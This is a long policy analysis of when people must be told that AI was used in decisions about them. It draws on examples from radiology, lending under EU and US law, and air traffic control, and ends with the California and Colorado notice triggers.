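A general notice such as "We may use AI in your care" applies to nearly every patient in a hospital with AI in its record system, so it does not help a patient with a worrying scan find out what happened to that scan.

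### A flagged chest scan

Suppose a man with a persistent cough has a chest scan at a hospital, and software marks a small spot on his lung. A radiologist sees the mark, judges that the spot needs watching and writes a report to the man's family doctor. The doctor reads it and tells him to have another scan in three months. He has never met the radiologist, and nobody has told him that software was involved.

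California's AB 3030 would not require anyone to tell the man about the AI, because the mark is a finding about an existing image and the software showed it to the radiologist rather than to him. Disclosure would probably not be required either if a language model had drafted the radiologist's report and the man had read it on the hospital's website. The report might then count as an AI-written message to a patient, but it would probably be exempt because the radiologist had reviewed it. A message that the family doctor drafted with AI and read before sending would be exempt too.

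A patient whose scan was marked by AI would get a disclaimer only if someone sent him an AI-written account of the result that no licensed provider had read. Even then, the disclaimer would cover the wording of the account, not the mark on the scan. Consent law would probably not require anyone to tell him about the mark either.

In Texas, SB 1188 probably requires the radiologist to disclose the AI, because the radiologist used it for diagnosis. It is less clear whether the man is one of "the practitioner's patients" when the two have never met. The better reading is that he is, because the radiologist made a diagnosis for him. Otherwise the law would not cover one of the most obvious diagnostic uses of AI. The family doctor probably doesn't have to tell him about the AI under the law, having only read the radiologist's report and not used the software.

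The radiologist's duty to disclose would apply whether or not the radiologist agreed with the software. If the radiologist had dismissed the mark as harmless, the man would still be entitled to know about the AI, though not necessarily that its result differed from the radiologist's reading.

HB 149 might also require the hospital or radiology practice that provided the scan to disclose the AI. On the broad reading, the man should get a notice by the day of the scan, or as soon as reasonably possible afterwards in an emergency. Before the scan, the hospital can only tell him that it uses AI to read images, because the software has not marked anything yet. On the narrow reading, the law does not require a notice, since he never interacted with the software.

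In Alberta, the radiologist has to tell the patient that AI was used and explain its role, benefits, risks and limitations. The family doctor's duty is less certain. The college's question covers what physicians must tell patients "when using AI", which suggests the college means the radiologist. But its answer doesn't specify who uses the AI, so a careful family doctor who knew about the software would mention it.

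The man's family doctor may well not know that AI was involved, because a radiology report can describe a spot on the lung without mentioning that software marked it first. AB 3030, the two Texas laws and the Alberta college's answer all cover what patients must be told, and none of them requires a radiologist to inform another doctor. A Texas hospital could notify the man through a link on its registration form without his family doctor knowing about the AI. If he then asked her how much the software had contributed, she would have to call the radiologist.

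Even a family doctor who knows that AI was involved may have trouble explaining its limits. US rules require makers of certified health record systems to supply a "model card", a summary of information about an algorithm, for AI that supports clinical decisions. Manatt Health reports that federal officials have proposed removing this requirement, although they had not issued a final rule by summer 2026. Without the requirement, hospitals would have less information to pass on.

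The radiologist could solve much of the problem by adding a sentence to the report, such as "Detection software marked this nodule, and I agree after reviewing the images." The family doctor would then know what to tell the patient, who could also read the sentence himself if the hospital posts reports online. If the radiologist looked at the images before turning on the software's marks, the report could mention that too.

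## Disclosure rules in lending

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give applicants reasons for refusing a loan, but it does not require them to mention AI. New European consumer credit rules require lenders to mention automated processing when they refuse a loan, but the applicant usually has to ask for the reasons.

### From the score to the loan officer

A credit score may come from a credit bureau, which collects records of people's debts and payments, or from the lender's own model. The lender's model may use the bureau's score, the application form and bank statements as inputs. It estimates how likely the applicant is to repay by comparing her with similar past borrowers.

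The lender then chooses cut-offs. It might approve everyone above an upper cut-off, refuse everyone below a lower one, and send the applications in between to a loan officer. The officer reads the file, sees the score and perhaps the factors that lowered it most, and decides. At another bank, an officer might handle every application but need a manager's permission to approve a loan when the score is too low.

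The applicant deals with a loan officer, who may know the applicant's score but not how the model produced it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, uses a bank employee with an AI credit assessment as an example of a partly automated decision. He warns that such employees may follow the computer's advice in order to reduce their responsibility. Loan officers have a further incentive to follow a low score, because they may have to explain overriding it if the borrower defaults, but nobody will ask about a refused applicant who would have repaid.

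### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right works as a prohibition, so applicants do not have to invoke it. A lender can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

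Three other articles require lenders to give people information about these decisions:

- Article 13 applies when the lender collects data from the applicant herself. It must tell her at that time that it makes automated decisions, and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.
- Article 14 requires the same information when the data come from somewhere else, such as a credit bureau.
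- Article 15 lets her request this information later. The organisation normally has a month to answer.

All three articles refer back to Article 22, so these duties usually don't apply when a loan officer makes a real decision. The lender must still tell the applicant why it uses her data and who receives it, but the articles do not clearly require it to mention a model. Under a non-binding recital, people should also know about profiling and its consequences.

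As a result, an applicant whom a computer refuses outright is entitled to more information than one whom a loan officer refuses after seeing the same score. EU data protection authorities tried to limit this effect in their 2018 guidelines, under which a person counts as involved only if he or she has the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result does not count. But an applicant cannot know how often her loan officer disagrees with the score.

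An applicant's right to see her own data does not depend on Article 22. The score is personal data, so she can ask for it even if the officer considered her case carefully. But she won't think to ask unless she suspects that a score exists.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reduced this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit bureau. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong.

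SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The state of Hesse's data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

Article 22 applied only if a decision based solely on automated processing had significantly affected OQ. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated, but the bureau had not refused the loan, and the lender that did might have involved a human. The CJEU resolved this by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers in almost all cases, and the CJEU took this as enough to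 show that the score affected people significantly.

The CJEU also pointed out that otherwise the bureau could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information. OQ would have had a right that nobody could fulfil. After the judgment, a bureau in SCHUFA's position must comply with Article 22 and the information duties, even if a loan officer signs every refusal letter.

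How far the judgment extends depends on lenders' practice. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, the result rested on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. Suppose 1,000 people fall below a bank's cut-off. If loan officers approve ten of them, the bank closely resembles those in the SCHUFA case. If they approve 300, the score probably doesn't count as the decision. The CJEU did not set a percentage, and an applicant would need the bank's internal figures to prove her case.

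The judgment also offers less guidance on lenders that build their own models. Such a lender has the information that SCHUFA's customers lacked, so it could argue that the gap that worried the court does not exist. The argument seems weak if the lender refuses nearly everyone with a low score. Accepting it would give applicants less protection merely because the lender calculated the score itself instead of buying it.

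### What the explanation must contain

In the next important case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told her enough. It had said only that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the court that later tried to enforce the ruling, the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

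An expert appointed by that court recommended giving her the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the results. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU instead held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard.

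The CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different data. A lender could write, "If your recorded monthly income had been €300 higher, your score would have been above our limit." This is far more useful to most applicants than a formula, because they learn which income figure to check and, if it is right, how far they are from getting the loan.

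Agencies can still try to protect trade secrets, but they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which normally denied people access if it would reveal a business secret.

This is a right to a real explanation, but only for decisions that Article 22 covers. It is also slow to enforce. When the CJEU ruled, more than five years had passed since CK won in the Austrian court, and her case still had to go back to a court in Vienna.

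### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a digital package separate from the law that postponed parts of the AI Act. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) criticised this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

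Several member states also wanted to keep the existing structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, presents a compromise that preserves the prohibition. It clarifies, importantly for lenders, that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) adds that a lender choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

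If this became law, banks could more easily justify having no loan officer. Applicants would no longer get a human decision unless they asked for one afterwards, but they would receive the information that Articles 13 to 15 require for solely automated decisions.

The Commission had proposed letting organisations refuse an access request made for purposes other than data protection. A lender could have tried to use that rule against a borrower who was denied a loan, since she usually wants the data in order to challenge the decision. The member states' draft would instead require the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as making a request only to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation.

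None of this is law yet, so lenders must still follow the original Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that final talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

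The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) is more useful to someone who deals with a loan officer. Article 18 applies when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the only basis for the decision. It therefore covers cases where an officer looks at a score and then makes his own decision.

The borrower can request human intervention, which the directive defines as three rights. She can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her point of view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. Because the directive lists these rights, a lender cannot refuse them on the grounds that a human already handled the application.

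Lenders must inform consumers of these rights. When they reject an application, they must tell the consumer without delay and, where applicable, explain that the assessment was based on automated processing, that the consumer can have a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. If they rejected the application because of a search in a credit database, they must also give the consumer the search result and details of the database.

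A lender that calculates a score as part of an assessment would find it hard to argue that the assessment involved automated processing but was not "based on" it, whatever weight the officer later gave the score. A lender might make that argument to justify leaving the automated part out of its letter.

The directive does not require banks to use the word "AI". Automated processing covers both simple points tables and machine-learning models, and the applicant may not learn which one the bank used. The AI Act's separate notice duty for credit scoring should make this clearer from December 2027.

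Member states had to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026. A directive works through national laws, so an applicant's rights also depend on whether her country has passed its law in time. The rules cover most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not business loans or mortgages, which have their own directive.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The main American rules come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant she can request them within 60 days.

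The reasons must be the principal ones that the lender actually relied on. Regulation B expressly rejects as insufficient a statement that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not achieve a qualifying score. A lender that uses a model to score applicants therefore has to identify what lowered the score, such as the applicant's income or length of employment.

The official commentary on Regulation B deals with the combination of a score and a loan officer more precisely than any of the EU rules:

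- If the lender refuses someone because of the score, the reasons must be factors that the model scored.
- If she passes the scoring stage and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must be factors that the officer reviewed.
- If the score neither approves nor refuses her and the officer decides, the reasons must come from both.

This requires the lender to work out which stage led to the refusal, but not to tell the applicant. She receives a single list of reasons that doesn't show whether a factor came from the model or the officer. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted against someone. A lender can list "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough.

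Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if a credit bureau's report contributed to the refusal. The lender must name the bureau, disclose the credit score it used and the main factors behind that score, and explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. So the applicant may learn that a score existed, but neither law requires the lender to tell her that it used AI.

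The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. A lender that cannot explain a model's refusals should therefore not use the model to refuse people. In 2023 the bureau added that lenders cannot tick the closest item on its sample form if it does not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

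The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender or applicant should check either circular's current status before citing it. Lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the circulars were withdrawn, because the circulars only interpret that duty. But the bureau's view would be less certain in difficult cases, such as how much detail a lender must give when a model finds a pattern in someone's spending.

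### One refused application

Suppose a nurse asks her bank for a loan of 15,000 euros or dollars to buy a car in January 2027. She has two part-time jobs, but the bank's model detects only one salary in her bank statements. Her score falls between the cut-offs. A loan officer sees the score, with income listed as the main weakness, reads the file for ten minutes and refuses the loan. The bank also used a credit bureau report, which contained nothing unusual.

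| | In an EU country | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| When she applies | How the bank uses her data, and her right to human intervention | Nothing about scoring or AI |
| When the bank refuses | The refusal, the use of automated processing, and how to contest the decision; the bank must send this without delay | The refusal, and either the main reasons or her right to ask for them; within 30 days of a complete application. If the bureau's report contributed, its name and score |
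| If she asks for more | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review; also a copy of her data, including the score, normally within a month | The reasons within 30 days, if the notice left them out; a free copy of the bureau's report |
| Does anyone mention AI? | Automated processing, but not necessarily AI | No |

In the United States, her letter might give "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as a reason. If she knows that her two salaries are enough, she may phone the bank and ask what income figure it used. But the letter does not have to include that figure, so she could easily conclude that the bank requires a higher income and give up. The free credit report would not help her, because the mistake is in the bank's own data.

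In the EU, the first letter might not mention income, but she would learn that software had assessed her and that she could contest the result. If she asked for an explanation, the bank would have to describe how the assessment had affected the decision, and a copy of her data should show only one salary. This would take an extra step, but she would have a better chance of finding the mistake and a right to have the bank review her application again.

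The nurse's rights under the GDPR depend on how much the officer relied on her score. If it had been below the lower cut-off, where the bank refuses almost everyone, she could rely on the SCHUFA judgment and claim the fuller information that Article 22 brings. Because the officer had a real choice and took ten minutes over it, she probably can't, even though the same wrong income figure affected both the model's score and his decision. The Consumer Credit Directive gives her similar help without requiring her to prove how much he relied on the score.

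### Reasons or a notice

If the nurse could have only the reasons or the notice, the reasons would help her more. They direct her to her income, while a sentence about AI would leave her guessing what had gone wrong. Reasons also help when the lender has made no mistake. An applicant with too much credit card debt can pay some of it off before she applies again, whether a model or an officer found the problem.

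Stated reasons have weaknesses, though. A model may combine hundreds of details, and a list of four factors simplifies how they worked together. Different methods of ranking the factors can produce different lists for the same refusal. A loan officer may also sincerely give a reason that he took from the screen. In the nurse's case, "income" could be listed as both the model's factor and the officer's, as if two independent assessments had agreed.

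A notice helps with problems that the reasons do not reveal. If the nurse knows that software read her bank statements, she has a reason to ask whether it found both salaries. She can also ask the bank to have someone add up her income from the payslips before looking at the score. Without the notice, she might resubmit the same documents and get the same result.

Lenders could easily explain both the reason for a refusal and the roles of the software and the loan officer, and tell applicants how to correct a mistake. For example, a bank could write: "Our software estimated your monthly income at 1,400 from your bank statements. This was the main reason for your score, which our loan officer considered before refusing the loan. If the figure is wrong, please send us your payslips." American law would not require the bank to mention the software or the income figure, and the Consumer Credit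 Directive would not require it to include the reason in its first letter.

One objection to giving detailed reasons is that they help people manipulate the model. For example, someone who learns the minimum income could invent a second job. But lenders can verify income, and most of the facts that matter to them, such as unpaid debts, are hard to falsify. The risk is greater for factors that applicants can change without becoming more likely to repay, such as the time of day they apply. A lender that relies heavily on such factors may have trouble defending them to the applicants it refuses.

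### Approved, but on worse terms

Now suppose the bank approves the nurse's loan at 9 percent instead of the 6 percent she would have got with both salaries counted. Over five years, she pays about 1,280 more. She has the car and never received a refusal letter, so she has little reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

In the United States, offering an applicant worse terms than she requested can count as adverse action, but not if she accepts the offer. Once the nurse accepts, Regulation B does not entitle her to reasons for the worse terms. If she had applied without naming a rate, she might not see the 9 percent as a worse offer.

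The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly fills this gap with a risk-based pricing notice. A lender must send one if it uses a credit report to set terms that are materially worse than those many of its other customers get. The notice tells the borrower that her report affected the terms and explains how to get a free copy. Instead of identifying these borrowers, many lenders can give every applicant a general notice with her credit score. The nurse would then see an accurate, ordinary bureau score but nothing about the salary that the bank's own model had missed.

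The EU's rules are better for her. The Consumer Credit Directive gives her a right to an explanation and a review if the assessment is automated, even if the lender does not refuse her credit. The directive also requires lenders to tell consumers when a personalised offer is based on automated processing. Article 22 of the GDPR is a less certain basis for her rights, because the SCHUFA case concerned a refusal and the CJEU did not decide whether a higher interest rate affects someone as significantly as a refusal does.

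Even so, the nurse would have to ask for the explanation, and people who have just got a loan seldom do. If the lender printed the income it had used next to the interest rate, she would see before signing that a salary was missing.

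## Air traffic control and the people on board

People on an aircraft don't have time to get a controller's decision reconsidered, whereas a refused borrower may have weeks to find a wrong figure and ask the bank to look again. Aviation therefore relies mainly on checking a tool before controllers use it, and on investigating afterwards if something goes wrong. Pilots and passengers are both affected persons, but pilots can sometimes act on what they know about a tool, while passengers in flight almost never can.

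### Which tools use AI

Much of the software in control rooms is older than today's AI. Since 2011, controllers at Britain's Swanwick centre have used iFACTS, which predicts flight paths up to 18 minutes ahead and warns of possible conflicts. Programs that work out the landing order at busy airports are even older. By September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had installed its Surface Awareness Initiative at 100 of the 220 airports due to receive it. The FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes it as a surveillance tool that shows controllers where aircraft and vehicles are on the ground.

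The clearest example of AI in live use is the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which the agency began using around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. FAA staff must review its recommendations. In its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA calls the system a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART therefore mostly affects when a flight leaves and which route it takes, and a pilot is unlikely to hear its output as an urgent radio call.

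AI that chooses instructions for individual aircraft is still at the research stage. In Project Bluebird, Britain's main air traffic provider, NATS, works with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the airspace over England. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a place to develop and test AI agents for air traffic control. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) bases the agents' tests on the basic course that NATS gives trainee controllers. According to the industry magazine Aerospace America, the partners also planned an experiment for 2026 in which an agent would receive live traffic data. NATS already uses the simulation to assess applicants for controller jobs, but this use doesn't direct any aircraft.

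### From a forecast to a change of altitude

Operation Blue Skies, a trial over the North Atlantic, comes closest to a case in which an AI suggestion reaches a pilot through a controller. It aims to reduce contrails, the ice trails behind aircraft, some of which warm the climate. According to ATC Network's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off*, the plan is for 20 to 40 test days in each of two winters, 2026–27 and 2027–28, during periods of lower traffic.

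Suppose a jet is flying from New York to London at 37,000 feet. Google's model combines weather data, satellite images and aircraft positions, and forecasts that the jet will leave a long-lasting contrail in the air ahead. A NATS controller uses the forecast to choose a new altitude, 35,000 feet, checks that no other aircraft is in the way, and sends the instruction. Over the ocean it usually arrives as a text message in the cockpit; nearer land, the controller would give it by radio. The pilot accepts the instruction and descends. Passengers may notice a slight change in engine noise.

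AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reports that NATS will train controllers on exactly what the trial involves but will not tell crews the reason for a change. Ian Jopson of NATS said that this was already fairly regular practice in all its airspace. Like the women in the Swedish mammography trial, pilots who have read about Operation Blue Skies will know only that AI might be involved.

About 10,000 flights a year will pass through the airspace during trial hours, and controllers will move a small percentage of them, according to GreenAir News. ABC News' *The UK and Google test changes to flight paths* (2026) puts the number moved in the hundreds over two winters. If the forecast is wrong, the likely result is some wasted fuel and no benefit to the climate. A collision would require a separate mistake, because the forecast doesn't show whether the new altitude is free.

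### What a pilot can refuse, and how quickly

Under US rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. A pilot who is unsure about an instruction must ask for clarification immediately, and one who cannot follow it safely, for example because the aircraft is too heavy to climb as fast as the controller wants, can reply "unable". But a pilot who has accepted a clearance may depart from it only if the controller agrees to a change, there is an emergency, or the aircraft's collision-avoidance system orders a manoeuvre.

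The time available ranges from hours to seconds. An airline may have hours to question a route that SMART recommended, and the crew of the jet over the Atlantic will usually have minutes to query the new altitude. A late warning of a conflict may leave only seconds. Controllers normally keep high-flying jets at the same height at least five nautical miles apart, and two jets flying straight towards each other at 480 knots each would close that gap in about 19 seconds. The on-board collision-avoidance system typically gives its order 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, and pilots should begin to respond within about five seconds.

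A collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows how little a crew can work out in that time. On 1 July 2002 a controller in Zurich told a Russian airliner to descend, 43 seconds before it hit a cargo jet. Seven seconds after the instruction began, the airliner's collision-avoidance system told the crew to climb. They kept descending, and the cargo jet also descended, as its own system had instructed. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. No AI was involved, but the crew had to choose between a human instruction and a machine's without knowing what the controller could see. Pilots now have a clear rule to follow the collision-avoidance system.

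Pilots can use knowledge of a tool's weaknesses if they get it before the flight. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in the British simulation that predicts where aircraft will go and has to allow for uncertainty about how each one performs. The crew knows things that such a model may have to estimate, such as the aircraft's weight. If pilots knew that a tool tended to overestimate how fast heavy jets climb, they could warn the controller early that they would need longer. If they were told only that AI had suggested the climb, they would not know what to correct and might hesitate over a good instruction.

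### What a passenger could do

Even if passengers learned before booking that controllers use AI, it would help them only a little, because competing airlines on the same route fly through the same airspace under the same controllers. A patient may find a hospital without a particular system, but a passenger who wanted to avoid the AI would have to take a train or stay at home.

Passengers are more likely to notice SMART through a delay. Someone who has missed a connection needs to know how long the delay will last and what the airline will do about it, whether a person or a program predicted the congestion. If the program repeatedly favoured one airport over another, a single passenger could hardly detect it, but airlines could, because they see thousands of their own flights. The FAA's fact sheet describes SMART as a way for the agency and the airlines to agree on routes and departure times.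 Airlines would be useful allies for delayed passengers, though an airline might accept a plan that suited its schedule but inconvenienced some of the people on board.

### Safety checks in place of notices

The EU's AI Act gives passengers no right to be told about the use of AI in air traffic control, so their protection depends on aviation rules. EU law requires an air traffic provider to assess the safety of a change to its system before making it, and the provider's regulator can review the assessment. The EU is also phasing in rules that make the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responsible for certifying equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart. Controllers also need training on a new system before they work with it. In the contrail trial, NATS is responsible for the safety assessment and the training.

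EASA's guidance on AI adds a scale for how authority is divided between people and machines. As Keane and colleagues summarise it, Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems team up with one, and Level 3 systems act with partial supervision or none. The guidance splits Level 1 into systems that supply information (1A) and those that support a decision (1B). The contrail forecast seems to belong in Level 1. SMART would too, if EASA's scale applied in the United States. Keane and colleagues place the Bluebird agents between Levels 2 and 3, because they can choose and carry out actions while a human keeps some power to override them.

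The level affects what it would be honest to tell a pilot. "The controller decided" can be accurate at Level 1 if the controller really considers the suggestion. Automation bias is a reason to test whether the controller does. At Level 3, the pilot might not be dealing with a human intermediary.

Keane and colleagues also show what a safety authority might ask to see. They are building an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to narrower claims and then to evidence. Their main claim is that the simulation is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. To support it, they might compare predicted flight paths with recorded ones and explain their chosen margin of error. They write down their assumptions so that others can challenge them. The case is unfinished, and it covers accuracy but not safety, because the simulation is not yet used to help control real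 flights. It still explains an AI system much more fully than any passenger notice could, and its readers are trained to find the gaps.

This arrangement works best when the people who check the tool are independent of those who want it. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the air traffic control provider, NATS. In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates its safety, although in different parts of the agency. The American public therefore has more reason to want information from outside the agency.

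Pilots and controllers report problems, and investigators examine the serious cases. The investigators can use recordings that no passenger could get, and international rules direct them to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. After the Überlingen collision, German investigators found that maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen, and that his employer had tolerated leaving one person on duty at night. Their report appeared almost two years after the collision. By then, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed the controller, the one person in the chain whom he held responsible. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four of the company's employees of negligent homicide.

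An investigation into an AI-assisted instruction would need the AI's output as well as the controller's words. A radio recording of "descend to flight level 350" doesn't show whether the controller thought of the instruction or clicked on a suggestion. Providers therefore have to save what the tool displayed, when it appeared and what the controller did next. Liability may also need new rules. Keane and colleagues note that the UK's Law Commission is examining the law on autonomous flight, particularly who is liable.

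### Telling pilots and the public more

These checks do not require secrecy, and there are easy ways to be more open. Pilots already have to read official notices about the airspace they will use. A notice about a new tool could explain what it does, where controllers are using it and its known mistakes, without taking any radio time. Briefed pilots would also write better incident reports. A crew that gets one odd altitude change will probably forget it, but pilots who know about the contrail trial might notice that several changes have taken them into turbulence.

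Unions could help collect such reports. BALPA, the British pilots' union, has welcomed the contrail trial and plans to monitor it. However, its statement describes contrail management as small changes "at the flight planning stage", while in the trial, controllers will change the altitude of aircraft. With a detailed briefing, the union could say whether it supports both.

Experience at Alaska Airlines suggests that professionals can come to accept a tool once they understand it. The airline's dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights, use software from the company that is building SMART. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Alaska manager Bret Peyton says the dispatchers were sceptical at first, and it took a while to persuade them that the software was "a decision-making aid". Alaska is a customer describing its own project, and sceptics quoted in the same report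 doubt the technology can scale up to the whole country.

The FAA could publish a list of the AI tools that controllers use, with the purpose and status of each. It was less open at first about SMART. The Air Current, a trade publication, reported that the agency was "quietly developing" the program while three companies competed to build it. The agency has since published a fact sheet, and it could easily go further, because it already runs a website on more than 10,000 air traffic modernisation projects and updates it monthly. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, October 2026) reported that Representative Don Beyer, a sceptic of the rollout, was partly reassured by "a good conversation" with the FAA's administrator. What reassured him might also interest his constituents, many of whom live near Washington's airports.

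Passengers have a better claim to be told after an incident, when they may be injured, grieving or deciding whether to sue. NATS's *Investor Centre* page lists the company's autumn 2026 reports on technical incidents, including one on 8 September. Such reports could routinely state whether an AI tool was in use and whether it contributed. Announcing this on the day of the incident would be riskier, because early guesses about causes are often wrong and people may blame the AI before anyone has examined the logs.

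### Notices during flight

Telling pilots about AI with every instruction would be a mistake. Only one person can speak on a radio frequency at a time, and a pilot who needs to report an engine failure has to wait for a gap. If a controller gives 200 instructions an hour, adding three seconds to each to mention AI would take up ten minutes of every hour. Pilots also have to listen for their own call sign and repeat instructions back correctly, and extra words give them more to mishear.

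A short reason can still be worth the time if it helps the pilot act. A crew that hears "traffic ahead" knows what to look for, and a crew that hears "to avoid a contrail" would know that it can safely ask to stay higher if it is short of fuel. The controller can give either reason without mentioning AI. In the contrail trial, NATS could include a reason in the text messages without taking up radio time, though it would then give up its aim of keeping everything normal for the crews.

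Announcements to passengers would distract the crew from more important work. US airline crews may not do non-essential tasks during take-off, landing and most flying below 10,000 feet, when controllers also give the most instructions. Higher up, there may be time for an announcement, but it would worry some passengers without giving them anything they could do about it.

### What pilots and passengers want

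Surveys of British adults show what they think of AI in aviation but not whether they want to be told about its use. Ipsos surveyed 1,217 people for NATS's *Aviation Index 2025* (2025), and half supported using AI to manage air traffic and routes. When asked about the disadvantages of AI in transport generally, 48 percent chose too little human oversight, and 29 percent chose not understanding how decisions are made.

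A year later, Ipsos surveyed another 1,220 people. NATS's *Public sees aviation as vital to UK economy and global connectivity* (2026) reports that 76 percent were uncomfortable with AI managing air traffic control without human oversight. The 2025 question did not rule out oversight, so the two results do not show that support collapsed. The 2026 result is also weak evidence about attitudes to tools like SMART, whose recommendations staff must review. The two surveys suggest that many people care about having a human in charge and would probably want to know if that changed.

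There seems to be no comparable survey of pilots. BALPA's statement gives the union's position but does not show how many members would want to know the reason for an altitude change. After the first winter of the contrail trial, NATS could identify the flights that controllers had moved, and the union could ask their crews whether knowing the reason would have changed what they did.

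## When to notify, what to say and who should say it

The details of a notice about AI determine whether it helps. A pilot, for example, can use a briefing about an AI tool before a flight but can do little with a sentence about it over the radio. Someone has to decide which uses of AI require a notice, what it should say, when people get it and who gives it to them.

### A score followed nine times in ten

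Suppose a rental manager decides on 100 applications for flats. A screening program gives each applicant a score, and the manager follows the score in 90 cases. A few words in the law, known as the trigger, determine whether the applicants have a right to be told about the score.

California's notice requirement is narrow. From 1 January 2027, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a notice when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in important matters such as housing and jobs. Technology does not count as replacing human decision-making if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

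A manager who reads every reference and usually agrees with the score can follow it 90 times without failing this test, and the applicants get no notice. They should get one if she approves whatever the screen shows, even if she overrules the score on a whim ten times.

The business must give notice before or when it collects the data, and nobody knows at that point how carefully the manager will read a file. A cautious landlord would notify everyone, but a confident one could assume that all its managers read carefully enough and notify nobody, and the applicants could not check. The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), would have avoided this problem by also covering technology that substantially facilitates a human's decision, but the final rules omit that wording.

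The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on the same day as California's rules. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision, meaning it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law covers the rental manager no matter how carefully she reads. The score may not have affected the ten cases in which she overruled it, but the landlord has to give notice beforehand, so all 100 applicants should be able to find out.

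Some details are still unsettled. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to a presumption of material influence in Colorado's draft rules. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the law. In late November, however, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the starting date.

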